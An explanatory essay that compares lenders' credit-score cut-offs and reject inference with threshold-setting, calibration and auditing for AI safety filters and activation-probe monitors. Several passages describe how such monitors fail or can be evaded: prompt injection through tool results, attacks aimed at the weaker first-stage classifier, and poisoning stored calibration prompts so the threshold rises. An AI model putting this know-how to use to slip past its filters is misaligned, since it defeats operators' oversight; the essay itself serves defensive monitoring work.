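A lender can set its cut-off at the applicant on whom it expects to break even. Suppose, for illustration, that a good loan earns $100 and a bad one loses $1,900. If an applicant's chance of default is p, the expected gain is (1 − p) × $100 and the expected loss is p × $1,900. The two are equal when p is 5%. On the scorecard scale described earlier, where 600 points stand for odds of 30 to 1 and 20 points double the odds, this puts the cut-off at about 587. Only the riskiest applicants accepted have a 5% chance of default, so the average borrower above the cut-off will be much safer.

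The same rule would tell a filter's operator to block an exchange whenever

chance of harm > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

where k is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. The table applies it to the example filter, again with equal bell curves and a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| k | Block when the chance of harm exceeds | Harmless exchanges blocked | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2.2% | 0.05% | 50% |
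| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 83% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 40% | 99.9% |

Operators usually start instead with the share of traffic they are willing to refuse, set the threshold to match, and accept whatever recall results. In the first row, an operator who limits this filter to refusing 0.05% of harmless exchanges is in effect treating one miss as only 45 times as bad as one false alarm. That ratio may be too high for rude jokes, but it is surely far too low for help with a nerve agent.

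A budget still makes sense because nobody knows how much harm one missed exchange about a pathogen does, and getting k wrong by a factor of 100 turns the filter from a minor nuisance into an unusable product. But setting a budget still involves a judgement about harm, because the budget implies a value of k. It is worth calculating that value for each category of harm and asking whether anyone would defend it.

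When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it put avoiding misses ahead of the usual limit on false alarms. The biology filter blocked even content that Anthropic considered "very likely benign", as a safety margin, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In the lender's terms, Anthropic set a very high k. It also made false alarms less annoying for users by switching them to a weaker model, which its launch announcement, quoted by Interconnects, called "a far better experience than an outright refusal". If a switch annoys users a tenth as much as a refusal, k is ten times higher for the same miss, and the threshold should be lower. Anthropic later cut false alarms by rewriting the filter's rules to exempt harmless uses, making new training data and retraining the filter, rather than by moving a threshold alone.

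### Refusal budgets in practice

To set a threshold by budget, the operator scores a large collection of ordinary exchanges and sets the threshold so that only the allowed share scores above it. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, and set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of them. Because every classifier had the same refusal rate on the same data, they could compare the classifiers fairly by how many attacks got through.

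The rate on WildChat only roughly predicted the rate in service. Two systems that Cunningham and colleagues calibrated this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. A third, whose main classifier had the same 0.1% setting, refused 0.036%. These rates were lower on real traffic than on the public data, but the attack detector MTK in the previous section raised more false alarms on real prompts than on the set used to tune it, so an operator can't assume that the rate will be lower in service.

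Anthropic's disclosures for newer models are hard to compare with these numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains in its summary that the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable. Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch and are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, but the summary gives no rate for either comparison. The website jc-aiwiki, summarising the June card for Fable 5, reports that a safeguard against frontier AI development, which quietly limits the model's help instead of refusing, affected about 0.03% of traffic. That traffic came from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A low average can hide a heavy burden on a few customers, since if those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests.

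The launch figure for Fable 5, more than 95% of sessions without a switch, is a rate per session, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks in a session. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates this effect for AI agents, which may trigger a check many times during one task. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, a task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The same formula can convert a session rate into a rate per exchange, but the result depends on session length. If 5% of sessions contain a switch, the rate per exchange is 0.26% for sessions of 20 exchanges but 0.05% for sessions of 100. A false alarm budget should therefore have a stated unit, and for agents the unit that matters to the user is usually the whole task.

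### Thresholds with guarantees

A threshold that flags 0.05% of a sample may flag more of the traffic that follows, simply by chance. Recent work borrows a method called conformal risk control to allow for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it in a system called CRC Monitor, which scores a response as the model writes it and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. Put in terms of a score that rises with harmfulness, their rule is to take the lowest threshold that satisfies

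(false alarms in the sample + 1) ÷ (harmless cases in the sample + 1) ≤ budget

The added 1 treats the next harmless case as a false alarm. With 10,000 harmless exchanges and a budget of 0.05%, the rule permits four false alarms in the sample instead of five. With fewer than 1,999 exchanges, no threshold satisfies the rule, because the left side exceeds 0.05% even with zero false alarms.

This guarantee holds on average over many possible samples, so an unlucky operator can still exceed the budget. Gao uses a stricter version that holds with a chosen confidence. If the threshold is the highest score among m harmless cases, it is too low only if none of the m came from the top-scoring share that the budget allows, which has probability (1 − budget)^m. Keeping that probability below 5% takes 59 cases for a budget of 5% and, by the same formula, 5,990 for a budget of 0.05%. One of Gao's four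 datasets had only 23 usable harmless cases, too few even for a 10% budget, so the procedure set no threshold. Most operators can collect 5,990 harmless exchanges in minutes.

However, a limit on false alarms does not guarantee high recall. In one of Gao's tests, an agent read tool results containing malicious instructions, and a monitor of its internal activations was used to predict whether it would obey them. The monitor had an AUC of 0.922, yet at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of work by Schirmer and colleagues, reports a similar but less extreme result. When allowed 20% false alarms, CRC Monitor caught almost 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset but only 32% in a set of red-teaming conversations, where a more complicated method caught 54%. The classifier that produced the scores had been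 trained for the first dataset but not the second. A 20% limit would also mean 200,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

Schirmer and colleagues also use the method to limit misses instead of false positives. An operator with 100 known harmful exchanges who wants to miss no more than 10% would choose the highest threshold that misses at most nine of them, and accept whatever false positive rate results. This is closer to what a company worried about weapons would like to promise, but the guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the sample. That assumption is fair for harmless users but not for attackers, so a guarantee on misses is much weaker than one on false positives.

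If the filter reads the protected model's activations, even the guarantee on false alarms no longer holds once the operator updates that model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model with a newer public version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058 in their 18 main comparisons, so a team that watched only the Gini would have missed the change. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it doubled in two and fell by half or more in one.

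Shire and Kim corrected the threshold by scoring the stored harmless prompts with the new model and picking a new threshold from those scores. This needed no new labels, and in the first nine comparisons it brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. However, the stored prompts then have to be protected from tampering. When the researchers replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt collection with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the filter flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. The threshold is set to flag the top-scoring 1% of the collection, and the planted prompts made up that 1%. If it were set to flag the top 0.05%, five planted prompts in 10,000 could be enough.

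### A cheap first look

Operators can ease the trade-off by using two classifiers. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a linear probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more compute. The system then combines both scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe, to decide whether to block. When the probe wrongly flags an exchange, the second check uses some extra computing time, but the user usually doesn't notice.

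Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of such a system:

total cost = cost of stage one + share passed on × cost of stage two

In their illustrative figures, running a probe costs 0.1% as much as running the protected model, and running a large classifier costs 25% as much. If the probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, the total would be about 1.5%, a seventeenth of the cost of running the classifier on everything.

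The KS cut-off makes sense here, although it was a poor choice for blocking. On the example filter, it sends 95 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones to the second stage. That is 5% of traffic, close to the share in Anthropic's system. Harmful exchanges make up 1 in 530 of those the second stage receives, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all traffic. To stay within 500 false alarms a day, the second classifier can flag at most 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives. Assuming it also catches 90% of the harmful ones, the system stops about 86 of the 100 harmful exchanges, compared with 50 for the single filter. The second stage has the harder job, though, because the first has already removed the easy harmless cases.

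If anything, the KS cut-off is too high for a first stage. It treats one miss as equal to 9,999 false alarms. If a second look costs a tenth of a cent, this values catching a harmful exchange at about $10. An operator who thinks the damage is greater should lower the first threshold as far as the computing budget allows. In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to pass on the vast majority of their known attacks, and this sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

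The second stage never checks what the first stage lets through, though, so attackers only need to fool the weaker classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn about this, and add that their own good results came from tests with attacks aimed at other defences. It helps if the two stages make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This makes a combined score harder to fool, but only for exchanges that reach the second stage.

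Similarly, many lenders accept clearly good applicants automatically, decline clearly bad ones, and refer those near the cut-off to an underwriter, who examines the application and can ask for payslips or an explanation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest a similar split for prompts, with a first stage that sorts them into definitely harmless, definitely harmful and unsure, and passes on only the unsure ones. Because harmful requests are rare, the "definitely harmful" group is very small. In the example, only 12 of the 100 harmful exchanges score high enough to be more likely harmful than not, so nearly everything suspicious belongs in the referral group.

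Another difference is that an underwriter can ask for new evidence, such as a payslip, whereas a second classifier only applies a better model to the same exchange. Human reviewers could add context, such as the rest of the account's history, but at two minutes each, the 50,000 daily referrals would take them nearly 1,700 hours. The 500 or so final flags would take about 17 hours.

### Can the score be read as a probability?

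The lender's rule needs a true chance of default for each applicant, and a good scorecard provides one. If 600 points stand for 30 to 1 odds of repayment, then about one in 31 borrowers with that score should default, and the lender can check this a year later. A model is calibrated when its predicted chances match the actual rates. If a calibrated filter gave 1,000 exchanges a score of 0.8, about 800 of them would be harmful.

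The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this error for nine open safety classifiers on 12 datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 for responses. Several of the classifiers gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, whether or not that confidence was warranted. Calibration was worse under attack. On a set of jailbreaks, WildGuard identified harmful prompts well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9 points.

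Newer models have improved only somewhat. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 classifiers and found average errors ranging from 8.75 points (for the paper's own model) to 25.8. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best average ranking ability but an error of 13.8 points, which rose to 23.5 on harmless questions with alarming words in them, such as how to kill a mosquito. *CorrectGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that estimate whether a safety filter's verdict is correct. They still ranked verdicts well on unfamiliar datasets, but the best of them had a calibration error of 20.6 points.

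These tests use data with plenty of harmful cases. On real traffic, where harmful cases are rare, the average calibration error can be low even when the filter's scores for flagged exchanges are far too high. Suppose the example filter assigns a 100% probability of harm to each of its 550 daily flags, but only 50 are harmful. The 500 wrong flags add just 0.05 percentage points to the average error, because the average covers a million exchanges. An operator therefore has to measure calibration among the high scores separately.

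Some of the mismatch comes from the base rate and is easy to correct. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and Lek and colleagues assume equal shares when they turn their score into a probability. In real traffic the odds start much lower. Shire and Kim cite Saerens and colleagues for the standard adjustment, which in terms of odds is:

corrected odds = model's odds × (real odds of harm ÷ odds of harm in the training data)

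A score of 0.99 from a model trained on equal shares of harmful and harmless exchanges means the odds of harm are 99 to 1. Multiplying by 1/9,999 gives odds of about 1 to 101, so the exchange has a 1% chance of being harmful. The score would have to reach 0.9999 for that chance to be 50%. On the scorecard's scale, this correction would be 266 points, more than three times the gap between the two loan applicants in the first section.

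The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed and that harmful exchanges in service look like those in training, which isn't true of new jailbreaks. It also requires the real base rate, which Lek and colleagues point out is often unknown. Other methods correct the model's overconfidence. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which shrinks all the scores towards the middle by a factor fitted on labelled data, worked better for responses. For prompts, they got better results from contextual calibration, which estimates the model's overall bias towards one verdict and subtracts it.

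An operator who sets the threshold by budget doesn't need the base-rate correction or temperature scaling. Both change every score without changing the order, so the same 0.05% of exchanges end up above the threshold. The operator does need probabilities to apply the lender's rule, for example to set a lower threshold for weapons than for hacking based on how much harm a miss would do in each.

The operator can get usable probabilities for the exchanges it flags by having people read them and counting the harmful ones in each score band. In the example, a month of flags would provide 16,500 labels.

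## Does reject inference work in lending?

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them, but its scorecard has to judge everyone who applies. Online lenders reject over 90% of loan requests, according to *Reject inference in credit scoring using semi-supervised machine learning algorithms* (2020). Reject inference means guessing whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. In the tests with the best data, the older methods seldom improved a scorecard much and sometimes made it worse, while one newer method helped modestly.

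### Why the outcomes are missing

Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" if the lender's decision depends only on attributes that the new model can also use:

P(accepted | attributes, outcome) = P(accepted | attributes)

The name is confusing because the lender's decisions don't have to be random. A lender meets the condition if it always follows its scorecard's cut-off and keeps a record of every attribute the scorecard used. If it accepts people with given attributes, their repayment is then a fair guide to how everyone with those attributes would repay.

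Loan outcomes are "missing not at random" if the lending decision depends partly on something that affects repayment but that the new model can't use. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of staff who reject applicants with a county court judgment (a British court order to pay a debt) even though the scorecard would accept them. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical recorded attributes, and an underwriter rejects 200 of them because of such judgments. If 30% of those 200 would default and 5% of the other 800 would, the lender's records show a default rate of 5% for these attributes, but the true rate is 10%. This can also happen without an underwriter, for instance when a privacy law forces a lender to drop an attribute that its old scorecard used.

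A lender can't test which of the two conditions it is in, because the test would need the missing outcomes (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021, *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*).

### Five ways to fill the gap

The methods are easiest to compare on a small, made-up case. A hundred applicants have nearly the same score on a new scorecard built from data on accepted borrowers. The old scorecard, which used somewhat different attributes, accepted 20 of them and rejected 80. Two of the 20 defaulted, so the new scorecard puts the chance of default at 10%.

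Extrapolation builds a model on the accepted borrowers, uses it to label each rejected applicant good or bad, then builds a second model on everyone. This assumes that the first model also holds for the rejects. Even if it does, the labelling can make the second model less accurate. With a cut-off of 50%, all 80 rejects are labelled "good" because each has only a 10% chance of default, so the second model estimates that 2 in 100 such people default instead of 10 in 100. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that this kind of labelling pushes predictions too close to 0 and 1. Another version counts each reject as one tenth of a defaulter, but they prove that for logistic regression this produces exactly the original scorecard.

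Reweighting, which lenders also call augmentation, leaves out rejected applicants and gives some accepted borrowers more weight. A first model estimates each applicant's chance of acceptance. The lender then weights each accepted borrower by 1 divided by that chance and rebuilds the scorecard. In the example, the chance is 20%, so each of the 20 accepted borrowers counts five times and the two defaults become ten. This method assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. The second assumption often fails. Ehrhardt and colleagues mention jobless people, who never get a loan, so no accepted borrowers can represent them in the data.

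With parcelling, the lender assumes that rejects are riskier than accepted borrowers with the same score. It sorts the rejects into score bands, multiplies the default rate in each band by a "prudence factor", and randomly labels that share of the rejects as bad. A factor of 1.15, which Ehrhardt and colleagues describe as common in-house practice, raises a 10% default rate to 11.5%, so about nine of the 80 rejects are labelled bad. Parcelling can handle outcomes that are missing not at random if the factor is right, but the model builder chooses the factor by judgement, and the lender's data can't confirm it.

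Self-learning extrapolates in small steps. The model labels only the rejects it is most confident about, adds them to the data, retrains and repeats. Our 80 applicants probably wouldn't be labelled in the early rounds, since 10% is neither very safe nor very risky. The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, but they don't, because the lender selected which applicants to accept. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, warn that early mistakes then spread through the later rounds.

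Their remedy, which the 2024 paper develops into "bias-aware self-learning", first discards the rejects least like accepted borrowers, because the model's predictions for them are unreliable, and those most like accepted borrowers, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression then scores the remaining rejects and labels only those with the highest and lowest predicted risk, marking more of them bad than good. A more powerful model then trains on the accepted borrowers and the newly labeled rejects.

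The last method, from the economist James Heckman, fits two equations together, one for acceptance and one for default. Each has an error term for whatever the recorded attributes don't explain. If underwriters act on real warning signs that nobody recorded, the two errors are correlated. The model uses that correlation to raise the estimate for the 80 rejects above 10%, by an amount that depends on the assumption that the errors follow bell curves. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) works through five possible situations and finds that the method helps in only one, where the lender's decisions used extra information that affects default and that the new model lacks. The method doesn't help if the old scorecard used court judgments mechanically and the new one leaves them out, because the acceptance equation then fits perfectly and has no error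 to correlate with the default error.

### Two populations that look the same

The records in the example fit any number of defaults from 2 to 82 among the 100 applicants, and each method produces a single number by adding an assumption. Hand and Henley concluded more generally, in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), that the distribution of rejected applicants can't help unless the lender makes additional assumptions. A lender may know the income, age and address of everyone it turned away without knowing whether they would have repaid.

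The two invented populations below show why. The lender accepts everyone with a high or middle income and rejects everyone with a low one.

| Income | Applicants | Decision | Defaults in population A | Defaults in population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | accept | 3 | 3 |
| Middle | 300 | accept | 9 | 9 |
| Low | 400 | reject | 16, if accepted | 80, if accepted |

The lender has identical files for populations A and B: 600 loans, 12 defaults and 400 rejected applicants with low incomes. In A, 4% of the rejected applicants would default, and in B, 20% would. The break-even default rate in the earlier lending example was 5%, so the lender should accept the rejected applicants in A and keep refusing those in B.

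The odds of repaying fall from 99 to 1 for high incomes to about 32 to 1 for middle incomes. A logistic regression that treats the three income groups as evenly spaced would therefore predict another threefold fall for low incomes, to about 10.6 to 1. That is a default rate of 8.7%, which is wrong for both populations, and the lender could not detect the error from its files.

*Lean Models and Reject Inference*, by Banasik and Crook, summarizes Hand and Henley's argument against reject inference. If one model describes all applicants, the lender can estimate it from accepted borrowers with some loss of precision but no bias to correct. If accepted and rejected applicants follow different models, the scorecard has the wrong form, and the lender should replace it instead of adjusting it. Banasik and Crook reply that a lender rarely knows which case is true, so it may use reject inference as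 a precaution.

Some methods do use the rejects' distribution, by adding the assumptions that Hand and Henley said they would need. Feelders (2000), in *Credit scoring and reject inference with mixture models*, assumes that applicants are a mixture of groups whose attributes follow distributions of a known type. The overall pattern of applicants, including rejects, then helps to locate each group, and Feelders found that this could improve a scorecard substantially. Ehrhardt and colleagues tried a similar model on artificial data that fitted the assumption, and it beat logistic regression when the cut-off was high. On real loans, it did slightly worse than logistic regression at low rejection rates and looked promising only at high ones. The method in *Bound and collapse Bayesian reject inference for credit scoring* (2012), which has its own model of the missing outcomes, improved classification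 on real data where outcomes were missing not at random. These results show that good assumptions can help, but a lender still has no way to check whether its own assumptions are good.

### Tests on people a lender would have rejected

A proper test of reject inference requires outcomes for people the lender would normally turn away. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, by Crook and Banasik, uses such data from a lender that accepted virtually everyone who applied for one product during a period in 1997. About 35% of the 12,208 applicants turned out bad, meaning the lender sent their accounts to debt recovery within 12 months. The lender also supplied the decision it would normally have made on each applicant.

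Crook and Banasik built one scorecard from the applicants a lender would have accepted and another from everyone who applied, then tested both on a separate sample of all applicants. The first had an AUC of 0.7818 and the second 0.7837, so perfect knowledge of the rejects would have added only 0.002. Reweighting lowered the AUC to 0.7765. But this lender was unusually generous. It would have accepted two thirds of applicants, nearly 30% of whom were bad, so a model could already learn much about risky people from the accepted borrowers.

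They therefore simulated stricter lenders. They built an acceptance model on the Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 applicants from England and Wales, and treated only the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% as accepted. A scorecard built from all the English and Welsh applicants had an AUC of 0.805.

| Share accepted | AUC, accepted borrowers only | AUC after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.782 | 0.737 |
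| 40% | 0.793 | 0.710 |
| 60% | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| 80% | 0.804 | 0.804 |

Reweighting did the most damage at the strict lenders, which had the most to gain from a method that worked. Extrapolation barely changed the share of applicants the scorecard classified correctly, and Crook and Banasik called it "both useless and harmless". In their 2007 paper, they also tried a two-equation model of Heckman's type. With 20% of applicants accepted, it raised the AUC only from 0.7842 to 0.7844, because the estimated correlation between the errors in its two equations was almost zero.

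A breakdown in the 2007 paper explains the trouble with reweighting. At the strictest cut-off, 167 accepted borrowers whom the acceptance model would have rejected had to represent 5,157 applicants. The bottom 37 represented 4,641 people, about 125 each. The 167 were also much too creditworthy to be representative. By the paper's counts, 17 of them (10%) defaulted, compared with 39% of the applicants outside the top fifth. A borrower who gets a loan despite a poor score may well have other strengths, but reweighting multiplies her influence as if she were typical. *Reject inference in survival analysis by augmentation* also reports "negative benefits only" from reweighting in a model that predicts when borrowers will default.

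Ehrhardt and colleagues tested several reject inference methods on three portfolios from the French lender Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, one of about 200,000 loans and two of about 30,000. They raised the cut-off step by step and hid the outcomes of borrowers who fell below it. No method was consistently better than using only the accepted borrowers, and the best one changed with the portfolio and the rejection rate. They recommend leaving rejects out unless the lender has real information about them, such as credit bureau records. This test is weaker than Crook and Banasik's because all of its "rejects" had passed the lender's real screening, so it can't show what happens with people the lender actually turned down.

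The most favourable evidence for reject inference comes from Kozodoi and colleagues' 2024 paper. Monedo, an online lender, had made 1,967 small loans in Spain to applicants it approved at random. Of these borrowers, 66% were at least three months late, compared with 39% of those its normal process accepted. Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards on data from the normal process and tested them on the random sample. The last column of the table gives the share of bad loans if the lender approved the 20% to 40% of applicants that each scorecard rated safest.

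| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted borrowers only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All rejects labelled bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Extrapolation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman, best version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting, best version | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Self-learning prevented about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. Kozodoi and colleagues put the gain at $2.97 per loan, based on an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the money on each default. The gain is worthwhile for a lender with many customers, though they call reject inference "a difficult problem with modest potential". The people who designed the method also tested it, and the outcomes came from one lender with very risky applicants. In their simulations, where 70% of applicants were bad, the method improved scorecards only when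 the lender accepted fewer than 20%. Heckman's model did better than self-learning when staff overrode more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions, but performed very badly when they overrode none.

### How the gap distorts measured performance

A lender that tests its scorecard only on accepted borrowers usually overestimates its accuracy. In Crook and Banasik's strictest case, the scorecard had an AUC of 0.865 (Gini 0.73) on accepted borrowers but 0.782 (Gini 0.56) on all applicants. Crook and Banasik called this difference the "accept analysis delusion". It shrank to 0.007 in AUC when the lender accepted 80% of applicants.

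Testing only on accepted borrowers also makes comparisons between models unreliable. In their 2019 paper, Kozodoi and colleagues trained many versions of a scorecard and ranked them by AUC, first on accepted borrowers and then on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so picking the best scorecard on accepted borrowers was about as good as picking one at random.

The 2024 paper offers a correction. The lender adds the rejects to the test set and gives each a random label, using the current scorecard's estimate as the chance of default. It calculates the AUC or any other measure, repeats this many times with new labels, and takes the average. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. The method relies on the current scorecard's estimates for the rejects, which may be poor, but in simulations even poor estimates were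 better than leaving the rejects out. Better evaluation also raised returns more than better training did. When Kozodoi and colleagues used the correction to choose how many applicants to accept, the return per dollar lent rose by up to 5.7 percentage points, compared with up to 2.1 for self-learning.

The distortion can also make a scorecard appear to improve after launch. Kritzinger and van Vuuren, in *A statistical technique to enhance application scorecard monitoring*, describe a scorecard with a Gini of 36% on accepted applicants at development and 48% on accepted accounts once it was in use. A new scorecard changes who gets a loan, so the two figures cover different groups of people. When Kritzinger and van Vuuren recalculated the development figure on a basis comparable with the later accounts, they got 45%. By this estimate, the change in who was accepted explains nine of the 12 points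 of apparent improvement, and the other three may be real.

### Accepting some rejects at random

A lender can avoid all these assumptions by accepting a few would-be rejects at random. Whose outcomes it sees then depends only on chance, not on anything an underwriter noticed. If it accepts one reject in 50, each of these borrowers counts as 50 people. This is reweighting again, but the lender has set the weights itself and every kind of applicant has a chance of acceptance. Random acceptance doesn't cover people who turn the loan down, for instance because another lender made them a better offer.

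The cost of the experiment depends on how often rejected applicants would default, which is what the lender wants to find out. Take the two invented populations and the earlier lender, which earns $100 on a good loan and loses $1,900 on a bad one. If it makes 100 loans to randomly chosen rejects, it should expect about four defaults in population A and 20 in population B, which is enough to tell the two apart. With those defaults, the lender earns $2,000 in A and learns that it has been refusing good business, while in B it loses $30,000.

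Building a new scorecard takes far more loans than estimating one default rate. At population B's rate, 5,000 random loans would lose $1.5 million. Ehrhardt and colleagues argue that a large enough sample would cost more than a bank would pay for a few extra Gini points. Monedo's sample had 1,967 loans, and 66% of the borrowers were bad. On the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume, which come partly from American statistics, such a sample would lose about $80 a loan, or roughly $158,000 in total.

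Lending to a small random sample of applicants can still be worth the money, because much of the accuracy lenders lose comes from not knowing the share of bad applicants. In Crook and Banasik's strictest case, the scorecard built on accepted borrowers classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for the one built on everyone. Moving only the first scorecard's cut-off to match the true share of bad applicants raised its accuracy to 72.6%, which closed about two thirds of the gap. A few hundred random loans would give a fair estimate of that share. According to Banasik and Crook's paper on lean models, the lender behind these data occasionally accepted the cost of lending to applicants it would normally reject so that it could build its scorecards without reject inference.

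Lenders can also choose which rejects to learn from. *Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) proposes lending to the rejected applicants whose outcomes should improve the model most, and weighing the extra losses against the improvement. This could produce training data more cheaply than lending to rejects at random. But because the chosen borrowers are not a representative sample of the rejects, the lender would still need to make some random loans to measure how well the scorecard works.

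## How can a filter's operator learn what it missed?

A filter's operator can read everything the filter blocked, whereas a lender never sees how the applicants it declined would have repaid. But the harmful exchanges that got through look like any others in the logs, so the operator has no sign of them.

The example filter with a Gini of 0.98 flags 550 exchanges a day, 50 of them harmful. The operator can calculate the filter's precision by reading the flagged exchanges, but not its recall, because recall also depends on the 50 harmful exchanges among the 999,450 that the filter allowed.

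Researchers call this a selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A filter's operator can solve it more easily than a lender can. Kozodoi and colleagues note that reweighting data to correct for past decisions gives biased results if the analyst misjudges how those decisions were made. The operator avoids this bias by choosing at random which allowed exchanges to read. A lender can similarly accept a few rejected applicants at random, but the operator's method takes only reviewers' time.

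Blocked exchanges also leave a gap in what the operator knows, though a smaller one. If the filter stops a prompt before the model answers, nobody knows what the model would have written or whether it would have refused. In a test by Sharma and colleagues, a model without a filter refused 14% of jailbreak attempts, so a filter wasn't needed for those. An operator can fill this gap by running a blocked prompt offline without the filter and judging the answer. But this answer may differ from the one the user would have received, and the process creates the text that the filter exists to prevent.

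With the filter, the system in that test refused over 95% of the attempts, which were attacks prepared for the test. For live traffic, the researchers report only that the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. To learn the filter's recall on live traffic, someone has to read exchanges that it allowed.

### A random sample usually finds nothing

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 allowed exchanges chosen at random, which takes them about 330 hours at two minutes each. On average, the sample contains half a harmful exchange. The chance that it contains none at all is:

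(1 − 50 ÷ 999,450)^10,000 ≈ 61%

A sample with no harmful exchanges still limits how many the filter is likely to have missed. If a share q of allowed exchanges is harmful, a sample of n contains none with probability (1 − q)^n, which drops to 5% when q is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 10,000, it gives 3 in 10,000, so the operator can be 95% confident that the filter misses no more than about 300 harmful exchanges a day. The filter actually misses 50 and catches 50, but the operator can conclude only, with the same confidence, that recall is at least 14%.

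If the sample contains one harmful exchange, the estimate rises to 100 misses a day, with a 95% range from about 3 to 560. To lower the limit to 10 a day, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 exchanges from one day's traffic and find none harmful, which would take 10,000 hours.

### Reading the highest scores first

The operator can learn more by using the filter's scores to choose which exchanges reviewers read. Many misses probably fall just below the threshold, so reviewers should read a larger share of the exchanges there. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring allowed exchanges. The bell curves from earlier sections would put about 34 there. The reviewers split their 10,000 readings equally between this group and the rest.

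| Group of allowed exchanges | Size | Read | Actual misses | Likely finds | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 10,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 20 | 40, give or take 6 |
| All others | 989,450 | 5,000 | 10 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 600 |

The 6 is one standard error, so a 95% range for the first group is about 28 to 52. To combine the groups, the operator scales up each one's finds by the share that reviewers read:

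estimated misses = N₁ × (x₁ ÷ n₁) + N₂ × (x₂ ÷ n₂)

N is the size of a group, n is the number read and x is the number of harmful exchanges found. The likely result is 10,000 × (20 ÷ 5,000) + 989,450 × (0 ÷ 5,000) = 40. Each harmful exchange found in the first group counts as two misses, and each one found in the second counts as 198. On about one day in 20, the reviewers will find a harmful exchange in the second group, and the estimate will rise from 40 to 238. The formula is right on average, but its estimate can be far off on any one day.

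The operator now knows that at least 28 or so misses lie near the threshold, so recall is probably below 64%. It can't rule out a recall of 7%, because the limit on misses in the second group is so loose. An audit like this can show that a filter is worse than its operator hoped, but not that it is good. Harmful exchanges from people who have learned to avoid high scores will be in the second group, where the operator learns least from each exchange it reads.

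If reviewers pooled 30 days of audits, covering 150,000 exchanges from the second group, and found none harmful, the limit would fall from 600 misses a day to 20. But that limit is an average for the month, so a new jailbreak used only in the last three days could have caused more than 20 misses a day.

Pinterest uses a more gradual version of this method. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. Instead of two groups, every item has its own chance of selection, in proportion to:

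views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of being selected. Dividing each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection then corrects for the oversampling of high-scoring items. In three policy areas, sampling this way raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

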